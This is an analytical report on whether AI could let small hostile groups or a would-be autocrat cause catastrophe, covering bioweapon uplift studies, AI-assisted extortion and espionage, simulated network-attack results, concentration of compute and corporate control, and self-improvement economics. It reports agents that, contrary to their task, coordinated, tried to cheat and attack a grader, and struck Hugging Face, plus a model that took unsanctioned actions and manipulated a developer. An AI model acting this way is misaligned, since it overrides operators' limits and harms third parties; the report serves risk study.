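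Some developers' tests can establish very little. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a study in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, though it acknowledged that the study was small and not statistically significant. Because every participant used an AI model, the results also cannot show whether either model is more useful than the internet. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but no published laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models with novices.

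Outside experts have run some checks, often while working for the AI companies. In April 2026, several of these testers said widely available chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, found one exchange "chilling" and thought the safeguards the company then added were insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

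Both sides could be right about the same conversation, because an expert like Relman can tell which answers are sound and might be able to use them, whereas Active Site's novices often could not tell good advice from bad. Experts quoted in the same account still thought an attack would take significant expertise.

More independent testing may come from Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant both to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up medical research. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Companies whose models the lab has reason to examine could provide up to two thirds of this money.

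In June 2026, four months after the laboratory trial was published, the companies' leaders still wanted more safeguards against AI-derived biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and senior figures from Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter calling for them, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports.

### From laboratory skill to a catastrophe

Even a large improvement in novices' laboratory skills might cause a much smaller increase in the risk of catastrophe. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. Among those who took a second survey after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

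The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of those without. This fivefold difference raised their median estimate of the risk to only 0.7 per cent, a little over twice the original figure. They evidently thought that other obstacles, such as a lack of motive, the difficulty of getting materials and the danger of being caught, would still stop most attacks.

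These forecasts deserve some caution because the forecasters had greatly overestimated how well participants would do with AI, and may have corrected too far after seeing the results. They expected only 7 per cent of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure might be due to bad advice. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would also be thousands of times smaller than Bostrom's threshold, so the forecasts are of little use for judging the risk that civilization will end.

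### AI in terrorist plots

People planning violence have already used AI. Drawing partly on documented plots, Kempkey and colleagues judge with moderate confidence that AI will probably increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, especially once agents become more capable. They are less sure that attacks will become more severe, which they call a "realistic possibility" because physical barriers still limit what a planner can carry out.

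A plot in which someone consulted a chatbot shows that attackers are willing to use AI. It shows uplift only if the plotter would have failed or given up without the chatbot, and police can seldom find that out. A mass attack resulting from such a plot also remains hypothetical. When Transformer examined the subject in February 2026, no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place.

Violent groups have so far found human teachers more useful than AI for learning practical skills. Mexican drug cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn more about flying drones in combat. Kempkey and colleagues stress that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread this way so far. People can learn in war zones how to use a weapon under real conditions and avoid countermeasures,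 which is harder to learn from an AI model.

The cartels' drone attacks increased more than fortyfold in two years, so an execution gap can close quickly once a group has the equipment and people to practise with it. But drones are sold openly, and a pilot who crashes one can try again the next day. A cartel also has money, territory and members it can send abroad for training, while a small hostile group usually has none of these.

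## Whether AI can replace the people a large operation needs

The coordination argument and the coup argument both depend on AI being able to replace human helpers, whom a small group lacks and a would-be dictator cannot fully trust. The best evidence so far comes from computer crime, where AI agents now do much of the work of skilled hackers.

### Crimes with a small staff

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money. The operation hit at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said one person with AI agents could now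 commit this kind of crime, which might once have required a team.

This criminal may not have worked alone. Constantinescu (2025), in *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign*, calls the culprit a gang. Klein's comparison is also an expert's judgement, not a measurement of how many people the same crime would have needed without AI.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to attacking, approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for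 one to four hours while its operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Checking can use up much of the labour that AI saves. Suppose a project takes 50 people and AI does a share s of their work. If checking a piece of work takes a fraction c of the time needed to do it by hand, then

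people needed = 50 × (1 − s) + 50 × s × c

The table sets s at 0.9, the top of Anthropic's range. The other figures are invented, including the earlier 2 per cent chance that any one helper exposes the plan.

| Situation | People needed | Chance that the plan stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 36% |
| AI whose work needs no checking | 5 | 90% |
| Checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work | about 10 | 82% |
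| Checking takes half as long as doing the work | about 28 | 57% |

In the last row, the project would still need 25 people even if AI took over the remaining tenth of the work. Halving the time spent on checking would reduce that to about 16. A plotter may therefore gain more from AI that makes fewer mistakes than from AI that does a larger share of the work.

The spies were not a small hostile group either. Anthropic describes them as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and they had built their own software to direct Claude. Anthropic thought that groups with less experience and money might now be able to run a similar campaign, but this one could not show that.

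Later cases partly support the prediction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who, acting alone, targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, took records of party donors and members, and built a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on AI access stolen from paying customers. In another case, two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates.

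Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. People still selected the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so giving the AI more autonomy saved labour but did not necessarily make the crime more serious.

Data theft is also possible with an unreliable AI. The hacktivist could fail against up to 28 targets and still do a great deal of damage with the rest. An attack that depends on a long series of steps against a single target can tolerate fewer failures.

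### Clerks, editors and managers

Large operations need office staff as well as specialists, and AI already does a good deal of office work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic ran a propaganda effort through a local radio station. According to Anthropic, he used Claude to draft employment contracts that required political loyalty, score his staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. The station still had human employees, but the AI did the work of a personnel office and helped one manager control them.

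A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. AI replaced the newsroom staff, but most of the articles that Anthropic found attracted little genuine attention.

Claude refused the most aggressive request in the Central African case, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the staff scores, he kept the weighting and gave it a neutral label. A human clerk with the same objections could have gone to a journalist. Anthropic first learned of the operation from outside investigators rather than from Claude.

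### Success rates on a simulated network

Individual criminal cases give little idea of how often AI fails at this kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI's success rates on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could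 be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second network, built around industrial control systems, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the whole 32-step simulation, while the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. That puts open-weight models roughly seven months behind on this test. AISI cautioned in July 2026 that open-weight models might take longer to match the more recent jumps in performance.

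Twenty hours is about half a working week for one person. These results are therefore good evidence that AI can replace a specialist for a few days, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a team for several months. AISI also gave the models access to the network at the start, used no human defenders and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms.

The lack of defenders matters a great deal when an attacker has to keep trying. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If each failure carried a 50 per cent risk that defenders would shut the attacker out for good, that chance would fall to about 46 per cent.

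A September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time in one company's simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it scored 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 for the older model, and could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The improvement in network attacks may therefore be less useful than it appears for a plotter who needs secrecy.

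### Twelve hundred agents at OpenAI

Replacing a whole staff would take many agents working together. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left for one another.

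OpenAI had given hacking exercises to the agents, which it meant to keep isolated. Many of the exercises were impossible by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered they could leave messages for others to find. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the shared message board. The agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work originating with this coordinator.

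The agents adopted signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid damaging one another's work, although coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Some ran experiments whose results would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own exercise. METR thinks the agents together reached several intermediate goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

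No hostile person directed the agents in this incident, so it shows that agents can coordinate but not that a small group can command them. OpenAI's instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness in each exercise, and hundreds of them dropped that task for a project that other agents had proposed. A plotter whose agents did the same could end up attacking the wrong victim. He might also attract attention, since heavy traffic from agents had caused an outage at OpenAI a few days earlier and prompted a security investigation.

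The agents also wasted most of their effort. Within hours they worked out how to get the answers to their exercises, but they assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Using more agents does not make a mistaken assumption easier to spot if they all share it.

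About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model. METR suggests this may explain how they understood one another's very terse messages, and an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. Agents working for two groups that hate each other would have conflicting instructions, so the incident provides little evidence about whether AI could bring such groups together.

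The attack does provide evidence about whether AI helpers would refuse. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Yet of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. At least one declined because the plan was malicious, according to a passage quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Among 533 human conspirators, more than a few would probably have objected, and any of them could have called the police.

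METR's investigation is itself an example of a few people doing a large job with AI. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models to read the transcripts. They say the work would have been impossible in that time without AI. But their AI analysts once overlooked a large amount of data and once reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR warns that the analysts may also have exaggerated how well the agents in the incident coordinated.

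### Helpers that stray

An AI agent that does more than its operator asked can expose the operator, as a human informer can. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and tried to manipulate a real software developer. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, as a plotter would want to do.

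Ten tests out of 122 is about 8 per cent. If a plotter's agents strayed at that rate, independently in each run, the chance that they would stray at least once in 20 runs would be about 80 per cent. Not every stray action would expose the plot, and the rate varies between models. But the chances of secrecy in the table above assume that the AI never exposes anyone.

### Translating Bun

A lawful project shows how much one skilled person can delegate to AI when secrecy doesn't matter. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a toolkit for JavaScript programmers, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimated that translating it would have taken a small team a full year. With AI the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at standard prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*.

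Sumner still had to manage the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that he at one stage found the agents too slow and reorganised them into four groups of 16. They then translated the code in about two days, with two critical reviews of every change. At first none of the code would compile, meaning the computer could not turn it into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. The result was good enough to use. In July the developer Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer and concluded that millions of devices were running it.

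The estimate of a year comes from Sumner, who has an interest in the result. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic and that he used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model. But even if a team could have done the job in three months, one engineer would still have finished it about eight times as fast.

Translation also suits AI unusually well. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and the compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code. Sumner had been writing Bun since 2021 and knew what a good result would look like. A plotter attempting something new has no working version to copy and may lack comparable expertise.

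OpenAI estimates that its agents finish 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. This suggests, roughly, that in a project made up of 100 such tasks, a person would have to intervene in, or take over, about 65. One person might cope with that many interruptions if each were short and all fell within a single field. If they ranged over biology, engineering and finance, the plotter would need several experts or would have to rely on the AI's explanation of what had gone wrong.

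### Physical work and positions of trust

In all these cases the AI worked on computers. The nearest thing to evidence about physical work is one researcher's use of Claude to plan bird flu experiments, over several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and does not claim that the researcher meant any harm. Its filters had limited the researcher to weaker models, so a stronger one might have helped more with the planning. Someone would still have had to do the experiments, and in Active Site's trial AI did not measurably help novices complete that kind of work.

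Buying materials is only partly desk work. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers, collect prices for about 40 items per tender and write to sellers without revealing who the goods were for. According to Anthropic, this replaced much of a clerk's work. But the sellers still had to agree to the sale and ship the goods, and any of them could have become suspicious.

Other helpers matter because of the position they hold. A guard can open a gate and a general can order troops to stay in barracks, but software can do neither until someone with authority puts it in that post. A hostile small group would have to break in or recruit an insider. A head of state could put the software there directly, which makes the coup argument stronger here. But that argument still depends on machines that can replace soldiers, and none of these cases tested such a machine.

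## How concentrated control over AI is

In the scenario from *AI-enabled coups*, Dr Reeves runs the only frontier AI project in the United States. Nobody has such a monopoly today. How close anyone is to having one depends on who owns the chips, who has the most capable model, who may use it and who can tell it what to do, and these are often different people.

### Chips and spending

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The data do not cover every chip, so the exact share is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners.

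OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each developer uses, regardless of who owns the chips. It measures this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

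| Developer | Use in December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that the five developers together probably used less than half.

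A developer that rents computing power depends on its supplier. Google supplies Anthropic with computing power and competes with it through Google DeepMind, so Google could in principle use its position as supplier to hold Anthropic back if Anthropic got too far ahead. Long contracts make that harder. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

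Spending on new capacity is just as concentrated. The table combines quarterly figures from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* with the companies' plans for the year, listed in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The figures cover all capital spending, most of which goes on chips and data centres.

| Company | July to September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
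|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $207 billion | $720–740 billion |

The same four companies spent $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Few others could afford to match that, but even these four are under financial strain. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, Finance.ua reports, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. A company that tried to become dominant through spending would have to keep persuading investors to fund it.

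The ranking can also change quickly. SpaceX, whose AI arm came last in Epoch's estimates, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, more than Amazon plans to spend on everything in 2026. OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. But SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a new data centre may strengthen its owner's rivals.

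### Who has the best model

The lead in capability changes much more often than the ownership of chips. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, but the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top in that period was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

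These figures describe models rather than companies. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, OpenAI's o3 is followed by the same company's o3-pro, so a company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models.

Some changes of lead are also too small to measure reliably. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025, it scored 144.6 against o1's 142.7. Their 90 per cent ranges overlapped, with Gemini's starting at 142.6 and o1's ending at 143.7, so o1 may have been the better model. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals roughly seven weeks of progress.

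The leading companies are also close together in users' votes. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. Votes on everyday questions may not reveal large differences in the models' ability to hack or do AI research, which would matter far more to someone seeking power.

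The gap between countries is wider and more stable. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

### Who may use it

Rankings of released models leave out models that developers keep for themselves, such as the ones that most sped up Anthropic's research. Insiders therefore already have some of the exclusive access that *AI-enabled coups* warns about. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far ahead these insiders are.

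Developers also decide who can use which functions. Filters limit what ordinary users can do, while outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute have worked without those filters. This access lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but only if the developer cooperates.

Insiders can also use AI on a much larger scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 to human staff. This monitoring may catch agents that misbehave, but it gives outsiders little protection against an executive who can change what the monitor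 looks for.

### Who can give the orders

Anthropic has disclosed in unusual detail who will control it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote in deciding how to cast them, so four people could presumably outvote all other shareholders. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) compares the structure with those of other founders who kept control after selling shares.

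A Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust could therefore obstruct a founder who tried to misuse the company. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

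Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty leaves them a lot of discretion. The board's safety and risk committee currently consists of the chief executive of Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

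These rules govern elections and board seats, but a coup using hidden loyalties would depend on who can retrain a model, change its instructions or approve a deployment. A small technical team might be able to do these things without a shareholder vote.

The outside checks are new and mostly concern other kinds of harm. On 29 September 2026, leading technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House for the industry to regulate itself. The next day, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, disclosed that it was investigating AI labs for potential harm to consumers (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

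The investigation has more force than the accord because the FTC can demand evidence. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of 4 November, it had not announced formal action against either company. The investigation also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their agents.

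A federal task force has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, after Anthropic and OpenAI delayed reporting some. President Trump created the task force, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson co-leads it. Eight states are also suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. These actions could uncover a company's misconduct, but none directly limits what a president could do with AI. The task force also gives Trump's administration more information about what the companies have.

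### What Amodei and Altman say about their own power

Gupta reports that in February 2026 Amodei told an Indian podcast he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, which he thought had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that in September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that the two major risks of AI were that a single company, person or country might use it to impose its interests on everyone else, and that humans might lose control of it.

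Both men have a stake in how governments respond. Amodei owned about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September, and the company expects a valuation of $1.5 trillion. He has called for slower development, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. An agreement that slowed everyone could help today's leading companies stay ahead. Altman wants international standards for assessing AI systems and their safeguards, which a company of OpenAI's size could meet more easily than a small new company.

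Neither man obviously gains much from telling governments that companies like his may be too powerful, and people with no shares in these companies have similar concerns. In a July 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. Concentration of power was among the five with the highest expected severity between 2025 and 2030.

Amodei's position is still awkward. According to Mowshowitz, the filing treats AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan and claims the company will lose to its rivals without it. AI that improves AI is also the most plausible way for one developer to gain a lead that nobody else could close.

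### Whether a lead can feed on itself

Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

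If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, but supervising it takes time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic used AI to rate the work and that developers have no standard method for such measurements. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, though a smaller speed-up could still matter.

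OpenAI similarly aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it believes it now has an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this kind of help would make progress speed up by itself, without more chips or human researchers. Their basic condition is

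a + (b × c) > 1

All three terms are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The first, a, is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of better ones, and it is usually well below 1 because the easy improvements come first. The second, b, is the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery, and the third, c, is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. If the total is below 1, growth gradually slows, and if it is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady exponential rate.

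A fairly small change in b can determine whether progress keeps accelerating. In an invented example, a is 0.4 and c is 5. If b is 0.1, the total is 0.9 and any acceleration fades. If AI becomes somewhat more useful to researchers and b rises to 0.15, the total is 1.15 and progress keeps accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual gain seems to have been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, that compounds to a 3.3-fold annual gain in research productivity, compared with the roughly sevenfold gain needed. On this estimate, the feedback from AI progress to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it has been getting stronger.

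The data behind the estimate are weak. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain among its own staff. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A shortage of chips might prevent one. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If AI produces ideas faster than a company can test them, extra AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. That would strengthen developers that own their hardware relative to those that rent it.

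Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when such a loop has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that improvements can start to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible, so a steady trend in public test scores is only weak evidence that no loop has begun. Progress can also be fast without such a loop, for example because companies are buying more chips.

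### Does anyone have a decisive advantage?

Even a strong feedback loop would not necessarily let one developer get far ahead of its rivals, because they may have the same loop. The next table applies the earlier formula for faster-than-exponential growth, which is invented, to delays of seven weeks and seven months. Seven weeks is the median time a model stays on top, which only roughly indicates how far behind a rival is. Seven months is the average gap between Chinese and American models.

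| Rival's level of capability | Leader seven weeks ahead | Leader seven months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times the rival's level | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 8 times |

On this curve, a seven-week lead is still a small advantage long after a seven-month lead has become an enormous one. Both advantages would grow less if growth were slower, and a seven-week lead would also become valuable later on the same curve.

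The lead in AI changes often, which is good evidence that no company has a decisive advantage now. It is weaker evidence about the future, since a developer could keep its best model private or be the first to reach a period of much faster growth. It could then use a few weeks' lead to do something its rivals couldn't reverse. But the figures on chips don't point to one likely winner, because the companies with the most hardware don't always have the best models, and five developers still have enough computing power to compete.

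Competition between companies is also less of a safeguard if one authority can give orders to all of them. All five developers in Epoch's estimates are based in the United States or belong to an American company. The US government has restricted a product, Fable 5, but making a company hand over its best model or build in a secret loyalty would be much harder, and the companies could resist in court. Still, a president who overcame that resistance would gain the leading models and most of the world's AI chips at once, with the nearest foreign competitor probably several months behind.

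## What makes the danger from hostile groups rise or fall

Concentrated control keeps the strongest models away from hostile small groups, but so far only for months at a time. After that, the expected harm depends on how often groups try, how often they succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. Several conditions can change these three factors even if the number of people who want mass death stays the same.

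### How soon anyone can download it

A group that can download a strong model can try more things without exposing itself and get better help with each. The faster such models spread, the more often groups will make attempts and the more likely each attempt is to succeed. Epoch AI and Britain's AISI have estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters.

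| Who measured it, and on what | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

*Open-weight models* is the source of Epoch AI's dates and hacking figure, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of AISI's figures. Together, the figures show no clear trend. AISI saw the gap narrow, but Epoch AI's later hacking figure is at the top of AISI's range, and the two organizations use different tests.

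The four-month estimate may also be too low for general ability. Epoch AI puts the average gap at eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of progress. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which makes the models look weaker, and the gap larger, than they are.

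A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

Lower prices also raise the danger, because an attacker who can afford to fail can keep trying. AISI reports that one long run on its simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. AISI cautions that its results cover only hacking, so they don't show how quickly open-weight models catch up in biology.

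### The exposed period

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Whether it is long enough depends on how long the defence takes. If both clocks start when a frontier model first has a dangerous ability, then

exposed period = time to deploy the defence − time until hostile groups gain the ability

A defence that takes 18 months leaves people exposed for 14 months if hostile groups gain the ability after four months, and for six months if they gain it after 12. If the groups take 18 months or longer, the defence arrives in time.

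| Time to deploy the defence | Groups gain the ability after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 14 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 32 months | 29 months | 24 months |

Suppose that each exposed month brings a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack (an invented figure). The chance of at least one attack is then about 13 per cent over 14 months and about 6 per cent over six months. Slowing diffusion by eight months would roughly halve the risk, and so would deploying the defence eight months sooner. Preparing before the ability exists also shortens the exposed period, and starting six months early would cut it from 14 months to eight.

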